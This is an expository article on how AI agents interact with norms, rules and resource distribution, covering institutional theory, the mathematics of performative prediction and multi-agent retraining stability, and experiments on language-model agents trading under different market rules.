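# AI agents embedded in social systems: how their actions change norms, rules and the distribution of resources

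## How agents, rules and resources affect one another

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over many steps. Firms use agents to set prices and trade securities, and agents can also prepare legal claims or draft submissions to a legislature. They do this work inside exchanges, courts and parliaments that people built for one another, where written rules and unwritten customs limit what an agent may do and largely determine what it gains by doing it. Agents' actions can in turn change the rules and the distribution of resources. For example, if agents filed thousands of small claims that no person would have bothered to bring, judges would have less time for other cases, and the legislature might raise the filing fee to reduce the number of claims. The higher fee would apply to people and software alike, changing who can afford to sue and how long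 later claims wait to be heard.

### The terms

Researchers use the word "agent" loosely. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) apply it to any active software, even the controller of a heating system, and to humans and organisations. The definition above is narrower, and two types of agent that fit it recur in the experiments. A language-model agent runs on a program that has learned from large amounts of text; it plans in words and acts by calling other software. A reinforcement learner adjusts its choices by trial and error to raise a numerical reward.

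A norm is an informal standard of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and may enforce by sanctions, such as refusing to do business. A rule is an explicit constraint that an authorised person or body has formally adopted. An institution is a lasting set of norms and rules, together with the means of enforcing and changing them. The distribution of resources is who holds how much of what the actors need, such as money, computing power or a judge's time.

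| | Market | Court | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A program that reprices a shop's stock every hour | A system that drafts and files small claims | A system that writes a trade association's comments on bills |
| Norm | Dealers honour a price they quoted by word of mouth | Lawyers grant each other short extensions as a courtesy | Members hear a colleague's first speech without interrupting |
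| Rule | The exchange's minimum price step | The deadline for an appeal | The quorum for a vote |
| Institution | A stock exchange, with its rulebook, trading customs and disciplinary staff | A small-claims court, with its procedure, customs and bailiffs | A parliament, with its standing orders, customs and presiding officer |
| Resource distribution | Who holds the shares and the cash | How judges' hours divide among cases | How the budget divides among regions |

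*Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) describes a test that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised for distinguishing norms from rules. A statement of who does what under which conditions ("sellers cut prices on Sunday night") describes a strategy. Adding "must", "may" or "must not" makes it a norm. It becomes a rule if it also has an "or else", a penalty that somebody is responsible for imposing. Traders who shun a cheat are enforcing a norm rather than a rule, because none of them has been given the job of enforcer.

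Written rules can differ from the rules people follow. *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* (Cole, 2017) distinguishes laws that match what people do, laws that match it only with the help of norms, and laws that have no evident relation to it. Cole argues that a law stops being a rule if enforcement falls low enough, though he sees no objective point at which this happens. An AI agent relying only on written law would therefore misjudge some of the constraints its human counterparts live under.

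### One turn of the loop

Let x stand for the current distribution of resources, n for the norms and r for the rules. The agents, and the people and firms around them, look at all three and act; a is the whole collection of their actions. A prime marks the value in the next period:

```
x' = f(x, a, r)
n' = h(n, a)
r' = g(r, x, a)
```

The function f describes how actions change holdings. A trade moves cash and shares, and a judgment moves money from a defendant to a claimant. f depends on r because the same trade or lawsuit pays differently under a different tax or fee. The function h describes how actors' behavior changes what others later expect of them. In the small-claims case, a firm that used to answer every letter of complaint may stop when most letters come from software, and after a while nobody thinks worse of the firm for it.

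The function g describes how rules change. It depends on the old rules, because most new rules amend old ones, and on the actions, which include votes, complaints and lobbying as well as the conduct that the rules are meant to control. It also depends on x, because what actors hold can affect whose votes and complaints count.

The frame is crude in places. Because h does not include r, a new law can shift a norm only by first changing what people do, though in reality a statute may well alter people's sense of decency directly. The three lines also keep the way agents choose fixed, while in practice it changes. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a reciprocal process in which people adapt to AI systems while user feedback, regulation and retraining alter the systems. Research on "performative" prediction covers one part of this process, in which deploying a model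 changes the data that later versions learn from.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, present a similar but more detailed frame for simulated economies. In each period, agents revise their beliefs, choose actions and update their own accounts. Another function then combines the results into prices, employment and other economy-wide figures, and a final function, Φ, revises the rules based on all of this. Φ plays the same role as g, but the frame has no separate term for norms.

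### Reinforcing and damping feedback

A small change to a rule may fade or grow, depending on how each turn of the feedback loop alters it. Suppose a quantity is d units from its usual level and each turn multiplies that gap by k, so that d' = kd. With k = 0.5, a gap of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1, which is damping feedback. With k = 1.5, the same gap grows to 12, 18 and 27, which is reinforcing feedback. A negative k means the correction overshoots. At k = −0.5 the gap still shrinks in size (−4, 2, −1), but at k = −1.5 it grows in size as it changes sign (−12, 18, −27), roughly as when a regulator reacts too strongly to each swing in a market and causes the next one. Real systems rarely have a constant k, and such growth eventually reaches a limit.

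Walking on the right-hand side of the pavement is a mild case of reinforcement. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) traces how it can grow from a habit into a norm. Some people keep right out of habit. The more of them there are, the fewer collisions a newcomer has by doing the same, so the benefit of conforming grows with each person who conforms. In time people come to think it proper, and they keep right even when nobody else is around. Mellema and colleagues add that when a legislature turns a norm into law, the wording tends to become more abstract, and the law no longer depends on many people following it.

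Institutions can strengthen themselves in a similar way, or undermine themselves. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, which builds on the theory of repeated games, uses the term "quasi-parameters" for conditions that actors can take as given in the short run but that the institution itself slowly changes. These changes may entrench the institution or end it without any outside shock. A model can therefore treat an exchange's rulebook as constant over an afternoon's trading, but probably not over ten years.

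### Ostrom's three levels

Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and groundwater, placed rules and choices on three levels. At the operational level, as McGinnis explains, people make practical decisions under existing rules, such as selling a share, filing a claim or landing a catch. At the collective-choice level, people with the authority to do so make the policies that bind operational decisions. At the constitutional level, actors settle who has that authority and what procedure they must follow. The levels are nested. *An Institutional Framework for Policy Analysis and Design* points out that corporate and tax law prescribe the form of the US public corporation, and that constitutional law in turn constrains corporate and tax law. In the notation above, operational decisions belong to a, collective choice changes r,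 and constitutional choice determines what g is.

Prohibition, the American ban on making and selling alcohol between 1920 and 1933, involved all three levels, and Cole uses it to show how behaviour at the operational level can undo a constitutional rule. At the constitutional level, Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment by two-thirds majorities and three-quarters of the states ratified it. At the collective-choice level, Congress passed the Volstead Act, over President Wilson's veto, to supply the details and exemptions. At the operational level, compliance was high at first. Then black markets grew, organised crime became rich and corrupted the police, and consumption climbed back towards its old level. The public turned against the ban, Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and enough states had ratified the Twenty-first Amendment by the end of the year. The feedback damped the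 change in the rules, but this took thirteen years, and resources shifted substantially in the meantime.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) takes up James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 argument that, at the constitutional level, people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on the rules for deciding them, because they don't know which side of a future decision they will be on. Agents that forecast their owners' future positions well would presumably weaken that reason for agreement. Actors who do badly at one level can also take the question to another, a tactic McGinnis calls level-shifting.

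### Four treatments of rule change

Models of the loop differ most in g. In the most common kind, g leaves the rules unchanged (r' = r). Han and colleagues searched the literature from 1950 to April 2026 and found 737 papers that simulate an economy of interacting agents. They sorted the papers into six levels. Most are in the lowest three, where agents may learn or reason in language but the rules stay as the modeller wrote them. At the fourth level, language-model traders in one simulated stock market build up a lasting library of strategies, but even there the market's rules do not change. Simulations in which the rules change are rare. Language models did most of the sorting, and the researchers checked doubtful cases. Because the keyword filter required an economic or financial term, the survey is better evidence about simulated markets than about models of courts or customs.

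Fixed rules help isolate a cause. An experimenter can alter one rule between two sets of runs, keep everything else the same, and attribute any difference beyond chance to that rule. But such a model cannot show whether the rule would last given the behaviour it produces. For example, a fixed-rule model of Prohibition might have predicted the black market, but it could not have predicted the repeal.

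Other modellers assign g to a separate rule-maker, which looks for the rule that scores best on some measure, such as total income or equality, once the agents have adjusted to it. Simulated tax policy is a standard example. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. A constitution here is a list of rules in ordinary language, each with a priority for cases where several apply. An automatic search looks for constitutions that keep a simulated society stable and discourage destructive behaviour. These models can show how agents adapt to a rule and whether the rule still works afterwards. But the modeller chooses the measure of success, and the model doesn't explain why a real regulator would pursue it or what happens if the agents can influence the regulator.

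Agents can also write the rules. In the simulated fishery of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents propose laws as short computer programs, vote on them, and live under whatever passes. Such simulations can show which rules agents are unwilling to enact. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes two rules for a game in which players pay into a common pot. An outside optimiser produced a rule telling players to spend one of their own tokens to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10 in the previous round. Agents deliberating among themselves set a minimum contribution of 1% of wealth, which nobody in the simulation was assigned to enforce. The paper's explanation is that a self-governing group is reluctant to legislate sanctions on its own members. Each example comes from a single run. Agents that write their own rules still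 don't control what Ostrom calls the constitutional level, because the experimenters decide who votes and what a law can affect.

The remaining treatment tilts g towards whoever holds resources. Suppose three actors hold 60, 30 and 10 units and want a trading fee of 0, 5 and 10 respectively. If each has an equal say and the fee is the average of what they want, it is 5. If each actor's say is proportional to their holdings, the fee is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.5. If the low fee then favours the richest actor and holdings move to 70, 20 and 10, the next fee is 2, because the actor who gained from the first change has more say in the second. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) argues that among agents the procedure for allocating resources can itself become a source of authority. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), whose design principles include regular revision of the rules,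 warns that giving authority to the best performers may end in institutional capture. Models with a tilt can show how concentration reinforces itself, but they cannot establish how strong the tilt is in an actual legislature or on an actual platform, because the modeller picks the weights, and that choice may decide whether k is above or below 1.

Han and colleagues place all simulations with changing rules on the same level, regardless of who changes the rules, unless the model also repeatedly corrects itself against real data. They note that the agents in these simulations are comparatively simple, such as reinforcement learners. In the literature they surveyed, the more sophisticated agents therefore mostly face fixed rules. The 2026 experiments with constitutions and voting have begun to combine sophisticated agents with changing rules.

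### When agents form a society

The loop needs only actors whose behaviour can affect norms, rules or resources. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) set stricter criteria for when a population of agents is a society in its own right. They name four properties and argue for each with a case that does not qualify as a society.

- Individualised objectives: each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against the others. The interests may be identical, as when every trader wants profit. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that together write software fail the test, because they serve one goal.
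- Shared rules and governance: the host system or platform imposes common constraints. Agents that meet across the open internet, with no common protocol and no means of settling disputes, do not qualify.
- Autonomy: the agents reason and act independently, though a user may give them the goal.
- Scale and complexity: many agents interact over time and produce patterns that nobody could read off from the individuals. Two or three haggling agents are too few. Chatbots that serve billions of users fail as well, since they have no lasting effect on one another.

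Lee and colleagues exclude conventional trading algorithms because the algorithms lack autonomy. These programs interact in large numbers, under strict rules and for the profit of particular firms, but they execute strategies that people wrote in advance. On this view, the society is one of firms, and any collective pattern results from human design choices. That last claim is open to question, because Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole that nobody can deduce from the single components, and they include deterministic software among the components. If they are right, simple programs can produce a market pattern that no firm designed. The distinction between autonomous agents and programs that follow prewritten strategies still matters for a regulator deciding whom to hold responsible, and it becomes harder to draw once a trading program learns its own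 strategy.

According to Lee and colleagues, no existing system has all four properties. One simulation was large enough, with 10,000 language-model agents, but the agents shared cooperative goals and the designers had fixed the governance. Experiments on collusion give agents conflicting interests, but often with only two agents in the market. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has many agents and open-ended interaction, but its public record does not show how far human users steer the posts. The paper is an argument and a review of other people's systems. It includes no experiment to test whether four is the right number, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a society may need further properties. Their second property requires only that agents live under common rules, so a population that could never change those rules would still meet it.

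## Agents that change the data they learn from

Many agents learn from data that their own earlier decisions helped to produce. A bank's lending agent, for example, learns from records of loans whose interest rates it set, and a higher rate makes a borrower more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out the basic mathematics of this feedback. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences such as "I promise" that carry out an action by being spoken.

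### Deploying and retraining a model

The process repeats four steps:

1. A firm trains a model on existing data and deploys it.
2. People react. Some change their behaviour to get a better score, for instance by closing a credit line. Others find that the model's decisions have changed their circumstances, as with the interest rate.
3. The next batch of data reflects those reactions.
4. The firm retrains the model on the new data and deploys it again.

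Let θ stand for the model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D links each θ to the data that the world produces once a firm has deployed that model. Retraining then follows one rule:

```
θ' = the settings with the lowest average error on D(θ)
```

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the map with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a bank with two equally large groups of customers. When the bank treats everyone alike, 70% of group A and 30% of group B miss a payment. The bank then deploys a model that forecasts missed payments, and charges more where the forecast is higher. Suppose each percentage point by which A's forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to A's original 70% rate, and each point by which B's forecast falls below 50% subtracts 0.2 points from B's original 30% rate. The first model forecasts 70% for A, so A's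 actual rate rises to 74%. The retrained model forecasts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. After another retraining it reaches 74.96%, and with further retraining it approaches 75%.

### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. The bank's stable model forecasts 75% for group A, because 75% of A then miss a payment. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce:

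```
θ_stable  = the θ with the lowest error on D(θ_stable)
θ_optimal = the θ with the lowest error on D(θ)
```

In the first line, the data are fixed while θ varies. In the second, they change with θ, so the answer can differ. The bank's stable model has an average squared error of 0.1875. A model that forecasts 83.3% for group A has a slightly lower error, 0.1833, even though only 76.7% of A then miss a payment. Its forecast is 6.7 points too high, but the harsher terms make A's customers more uniform and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the error by more than the inaccurate forecast raises it. Retraining would move the bank away from this model, since the missed-payment rate in the new data would be 76.7%. "Optimal" refers only to the model's error, and group A misses more payments than under the stable model.

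One round of retraining is enough to check whether a model is stable, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking whether it is optimal requires comparing it with every other possible model, each on the data that model would produce. A firm that retrains on schedule is therefore looking for a stable model, whether or not it knows that its predictions affect anyone.

### When retraining settles

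Some systems have no stable model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Road traffic can behave similarly, because drivers fill a side road when a navigation app shows it as clear and avoid it when the app shows a jam. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) calls such forecasts self-negating and gives job training as another example. Someone with a high predicted risk of long unemployment can be given a place on a course because of that forecast and, if the course works, find a job sooner.

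The main convergence result depends on three quantities, for which the papers use differing letters:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when θ changes by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other, as if they were piles of earth.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the error curve changes when the data or the settings change.
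- μ is the minimum curvature of the error curve, which measures how sharply the error rises as θ leaves its best value. A curve with μ above zero everywhere is strongly convex.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if εβ/μ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/μ. This ratio is an upper limit on the size of the multiplier k from the simple feedback model. For the bank, k is 0.2, so the gap between the forecast and 75% falls from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may or may not converge. The result requires the error curve to bend, because if it is a straight line, even a tiny sensitivity can leave the model jumping between two extremes.

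### Several learners

A bank's data also depend on what other banks do, since an applicant may tailor the same profile to all of them. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extended the theory to several learners whose models jointly determine the data. Ride-hailing platforms are one of their cases. Passengers compare apps, so the demand that one platform observes depends on its rivals' prices as well as its own. Narang and colleagues combine the learners' sensitivities into a single number:

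```
R = √[ (ε₁β₁/μ)² + (ε₂β₂/μ)² + ... ]
```

Here εᵢ limits how far learner i's data can move when the learners' models change, βᵢ plays the same role as before, and μ is a curvature that holds for the whole system. If R is below 1, repeated retraining leads to a unique stable equilibrium, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most R.

At this equilibrium, no learner could reduce its error if the data stayed the same. A platform that understood its own influence might still want to change its prices, because the change would also shift demand. At a Nash equilibrium, no learner can gain by changing its model alone, even counting the effect on its own data. Narang and colleagues leave open which kind of equilibrium is generally better for society.

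In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied many learners that forecast the same outcome and together have a large influence on it. Each learner's model shifts the outcome in the opposite direction, in proportion to an influence λᵢ, which could represent a hedge fund's capital. These influences sum to L. In each round, a learner takes a step of size η towards a better model instead of retraining completely. Piliouras and Yu prove under some technical conditions that, with the influences held fixed, small enough steps lead to the stable point. But for any fixed step size, however small, the system becomes chaotic once L is large enough.

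Their simulation shows the change. It tracks one number, which starts at 0.2 and has its stable value at 0.7. With small steps it settles at 0.7. With L = 14 and η = 0.05 it never settles during the 100 rounds of the run. Their equation explains the difference, because near the stable value each round multiplies the gap by

```
k = 1 − 4.2 × η × (1 + L)
```

At L = 14 and η = 0.05, k is −2.15, so each correction overshoots and leaves a gap more than twice as large. If every learner has an influence of 1, eight learners with this step size will return to the stable value after a small disturbance (k = −0.89), but nine will not (k = −1.1). The nine may instead fall into a regular cycle, and chaos requires a larger L. Piliouras and Yu prove a form called Li–Yorke chaos, in which there are infinitely many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close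 and then separate.

The proof assumes that all learners share a step size and a starting model, so they behave as one. It does not establish that a varied population would become chaotic. The result still suggests that caution by each firm may not be enough, because a step size that is safe in a small market can become unsafe when more firms join.

### The reflexivity matrix

A single number such as R hides who affects whom. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, replace it with a table of pairwise influences, which they call the reflexivity matrix and write as Γ. The entry in row i and column j is

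```
Γ_ij = a_ij / μ_i
```

Agent i's average error can be pictured as a bowl with its best model at the bottom. When agent j deploys a different model, the data change and the bowl tilts. The number a_ij is an upper bound on how much the slope of i's error can change per unit change in j's model, and μ_i is the minimum curvature of i's bowl. The more sharply a bowl curves, the less a given tilt moves its lowest point, so a_ij/μ_i limits how far i's best model can move per unit change in j's model. The diagonal entries, such as a_11/μ_1, describe an agent's effect on itself through the data. With only one agent, the matrix reduces to a single ratio of the kind in Perdomo and colleagues' condition.

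Retraining converges if the spectral radius of Γ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Suppose two histories of the same system begin with different models, and d lists the initial gap between them for each agent. The gaps are at most Γd after one round and Γᵗd after t rounds. The spectral radius gives the long-run factor by which each multiplication by Γ enlarges or shrinks such a list. If it is below 1, Γᵗ shrinks to zero as t grows, so all histories lead to the same models, which form the unique stable equilibrium.

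The simplest example has two agents that each follow the other with strength c:

```
Γ = | 0  c |
    | c  0 |
```

The spectral radius is c. Suppose both agents begin 1 unit above their equilibrium. At c = 0.5, the deviation shrinks to 0.5 and then 0.25, but at c = 1.2 it grows to 1.2 and then 1.44. When c is just below 1, the agents converge slowly. A deviation falls below a thousandth of its original size after 10 rounds at c = 0.5, and after 688 rounds at c = 0.99.

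The matrix can guarantee stability where R cannot. For this pair, R is c√2, so at c = 0.8 it is 1.13, which is too high to guarantee stability, but the matrix's spectral radius is 0.8, which is low enough. The advantage grows with the number of agents. If 100 agents form a ring and each follows only its neighbour, R guarantees convergence only for c below 0.1, but the matrix does so for any c below 1.

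A deviation can grow at first even when the spectral radius is below 1. Suppose agent 1 follows agent 2 with strength 3, while agent 2 follows agent 1 with strength 0.2. The spectral radius is √0.6, or about 0.77. If agent 2 starts 1 unit off, agent 1 is 3 units off after one round, and agent 2 is 0.6 units off after two. The disturbance then dies away, but the threefold jump could do a good deal of harm first. Mahrous and Di Pietro found similar temporary growth in a simulation with 100 agents.

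### What happens above 1

The result for spectral radii above 1 is much narrower. For every spectral radius above 1 and up to 2, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct a system on which every decentralised learner fails. A learner is decentralised if each agent uses only its own past actions and observations. In the constructed system, the world is in one of two states, unknown to the agents. The right models for the two states are far apart, but the agents' signals are so noisy that early data barely distinguish the states. Averaged over the two states, the agents' expected excess error then grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds.

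This holds only up to a horizon proportional to 1/(spectral radius − 1). With the proof's constant, the horizon is 50 rounds at a radius of 1.01 and 5 rounds at 1.1. Pooling information does not help in these systems, because the proof also covers a central learner that sees every signal. Other systems with a spectral radius above 1 may be learnable. Even where plain retraining diverges, a learner with enough data could in principle estimate the equilibrium and move there directly.

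So a radius above 1 means that convergence is no longer guaranteed, but a given market may still be stable.

### Influences that cancel out

One reason for caution is that the matrix Γ records the size of each influence but not its sign. Suppose each of two agents keeps 0.6 of its own deviation from equilibrium from one round to the next, and agent 1 follows agent 2 with strength 0.6. Agent 1 starts 1 unit from its equilibrium and agent 2 starts at its own. If agent 2 also follows agent 1 with strength 0.6, both agents are 1.04 units from equilibrium after four rounds and still moving away. If agent 2 instead moves against agent 1 with the same strength, after four rounds agent 1 is 0.52 units from equilibrium, on the opposite side, and agent 2 is back at its equilibrium. The spectral radius of Γ is 1.2 in both cases, so the test does not distinguish a damping influence from a reinforcing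 one.

The choice of remedy also depends on the sign. An agent whose own influence multiplies its deviation by −1.2 can stop the overshooting from growing by moving only halfway to its retrained model, which changes the factor to −0.1. But if two agents follow each other with strength 1.2, halfway updates lower the factor only to 1.1, so deviations still grow. Mahrous and Di Pietro also discuss penalising each agent for moving away from a reference model. The penalty adds to μ_i, so with a_ij = 1.2 and μ_i = 1, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the ratio to 0.8. However, the penalty generally moves the equilibrium too.

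The convergence theorem also assumes that all agents retrain at the same moment, so it does not cover firms that retrain on different schedules. It assumes exact retraining too, but small errors are tolerable. If each round multiplies the agents' distance from equilibrium by 0.5 and adds an error of at most 0.1, they end up within 0.2 of equilibrium. With a factor of 0.9, that bound rises to 1.

Strong convexity is a more serious restriction. Language-model agents are built on neural networks, whose error does not generally form a single smooth bowl as their parameters vary. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore describe how the data respond to a network's predictions instead of its parameters. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, letting deployment change the mix of people in the data abruptly,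 provided that no type of person disappears or newly appears. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, do not require the data to respond smoothly, but their guarantee concerns a random draw from the history of deployed models, and the latest model on its own may not be stable.

### Rules as part of the environment

These models don't represent rules separately. Usury laws, filing fees and a platform's terms of service all affect how people react to a deployed model, so they are built into D. Perdomo and colleagues require D to stay the same over time (r' = r in the notation of the feedback loop), so deploying the same model on two different dates must produce the same data. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment has no memory and reacts to each model as if it were the first.

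If a legislature changes a rule, D changes, and the old stable model may no longer be stable. A single change is easy to handle by calculating the new equilibrium. Repeated changes are harder, because a system can be stable under each of two rules but unstable when a rule-maker switches between them. Suppose one rule requires firm 2 to publish its prices early, so that firm 1 follows firm 2 with strength 2 and firm 2 ignores firm 1. Another rule reverses the roles. Under either rule alone, the spectral radius is 0 and a disturbance disappears within two rounds. If the rules alternate every round, a deviation of 1 in firm 2's prices becomes 2 in firm 1's, then 4 in firm 2's, and keeps doubling. Mahrous and Di Pietro keep Γ fixed and leave changing matrices to later work. A regulator who reacts to agents with a delay could unintentionally cause this kind of switching.

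### Measured effects

Some of the best evidence about a complete loop comes from house prices. Zillow, an American property website, publishes an automated valuation of each home, the Zestimate. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, used updates to Zillow's algorithm as outside shocks, since an update changes a home's valuation when nothing about the home has changed. Listing and selling outcomes responded significantly to these changes, and after a listing or sale, Zillow soon revised its valuations of that home and comparable ones. Fu and colleagues estimate that every effect from one stage of the selling process to the next was below one, and disturbances died out in their simulations. They also found that the disturbance from the declaration of a national emergency in March 2020 faded within a few months. The study covers one company's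 algorithm in one kind of market, so it provides little evidence about markets where several algorithms respond to one another within seconds.

Shuyi Yu (2020) found the first half of the same loop in 120,482 property sales around Philadelphia, where sale prices responded to outside shocks in the Zestimate. The published valuation can also change who gains from a sale. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* reports that the Zestimate reduces sellers' uncertainty, so they can hold out for buyers who value the home more, and that buyers and sellers both gain on average. NYU Stern's summary of that research, *Zillow's Zestimate*, puts the increase in seller profit at 4.36%.

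*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) reinterprets earlier data on search advertisements as a measure of how far a platform can steer behaviour. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of about 0.023. This figure covers the effect of ranking on clicks, but not the later step in which the platform retrains on those clicks.

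Schools often predict bad outcomes in order to prevent them. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. If fewer pupils drop out as a result, accurate warnings could look like false alarms. Wisconsin scored pupils' risk of dropping out from 2012 to 2023, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. Without such records, it is hard to tell whether a pupil who was flagged but stayed in school had been helped or was never likely to drop out.

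An experiment can separate them more directly. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose giving different groups different predictions and testing whether their outcomes diverge. They derive how many cases the test needs and show that, with too few, a real effect can be indistinguishable from no effect. Measuring the reflexivity matrix would be harder. Each a_ij describes how the slope of agent i's error would have changed if agent j had deployed another model. A common shock, such as a recession, can affect both agents at once. A firm can randomise its own predictions, but it would also need independent variation in its competitors' models, which they have little reason to provide.

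## How rules and early advantages divide resources among agents

When a buyer values a good at 100 and the seller's cost is 30, a sale at any price in between produces a total gain of 70, which economists call the surplus. The price determines how the two sides share it. In a market with several buyers and sellers, the trading rules affect both the size of the surplus and its division, even if the agents stay the same. Under the same rules, a better agent can also win its owner a larger share, and an owner who reinvests the gain starts the next round with an advantage.

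### One market under five rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, measured the effect of rules in a small market of language-model agents. Four buyers valued the good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade once per period. The best possible outcome is three trades between the three keenest buyers and the three cheapest sellers, which yields 260 − 140 = 120 units of surplus. A competitive price would lie between 65 and 70. The agents knew only their own value or cost and the market's public history. Chupilkin kept all this constant and varied the trading rule:

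- Call market: everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- Posted offer: each seller posts a take-it-or-leave-it price, and the buyers simultaneously choose one seller each or pass.
- Posted bid: the buyers post the prices and the sellers choose.
- Continuous double auction: agents arrive one at a time in random order, and each accepts a standing offer, posts a new one or passes.
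- Bilateral bargaining: chance pairs each buyer with a seller, both name one price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

Four models each played ten markets under every rule, and each market lasted five periods, for a total of 1,000 market-periods. The percentages below are shares of the 120 possible units.

| Rule | All models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trades per period |
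|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 2.42 |
| Posted offer | 66.5% | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 1.52 |
| Posted bid | 66.2% | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 1.91 |

In the call market, agents only have to state a price, and the program does the matching. Posted prices lose trades partly because two buyers who choose the same seller cannot both have the good. Bilateral bargaining loses value to bad pairings as well as failed negotiations. If every pairing is equally likely, even perfect bargainers average only about 101 units, or 84% of the maximum, because a buyer who values the good highly sometimes meets a high-cost seller. Gemini's 81.0% is therefore close to the best expected result,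 while Sonnet's agents, at 33.2%, often failed to agree when both sides could have gained.

The models rank differently under different market rules. Gemini is the best of the four in the call market and in bilateral bargaining, but by far the worst in the continuous double auction. A firm that tested its agents under one exchange's rules could easily pick the wrong model for another exchange.

### Why the side that posts prices earns less

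Buyers took 83.7% of the realised surplus when sellers posted the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. That is roughly 67 units for buyers in the first case and 11 in the second. These unit figures are approximate because they come from multiplying two averages, and Chupilkin calculated the shares only from periods with some surplus.

Prices were low when sellers posted them and high when buyers did, so they favored the side that received the take-it-or-leave-it offers. Chupilkin suggests that the posting side often makes its offers generous enough to win acceptance, because a seller who posts a price has one chance per period, competes with three others and earns nothing if nobody accepts. For example, if a seller with a cost of 30 asks 45 and a buyer who values the good at 100 accepts, the seller gains 15 and the buyer 55. At a price of 67, the seller would gain 37 and the buyer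 33. This explanation fits the observed prices, but Chupilkin did not test it separately.

Moving from one posted-price rule to the other shifts about 55 units of surplus between the two sides, nearly half of the total possible. Each side therefore has a reason to lobby whoever writes the exchange's rules. The exact figures probably depend on the setting, because the experiment used only one set of values and costs, and its 2025 models had not been trained as traders.

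### Stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a week-long market for used goods in which language-model agents did all the trading. The participants were 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. Once trading began, nobody could intervene. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant was equally likely to get Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

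In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Comparing sales of the same items across all four markets, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. Some of the difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than haggling better, because the agents chose their own deals.

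The participants hardly noticed the gap. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had obtained for them. Owners who don't notice a loss have little reason to switch agents, which removes one way the gap might close.

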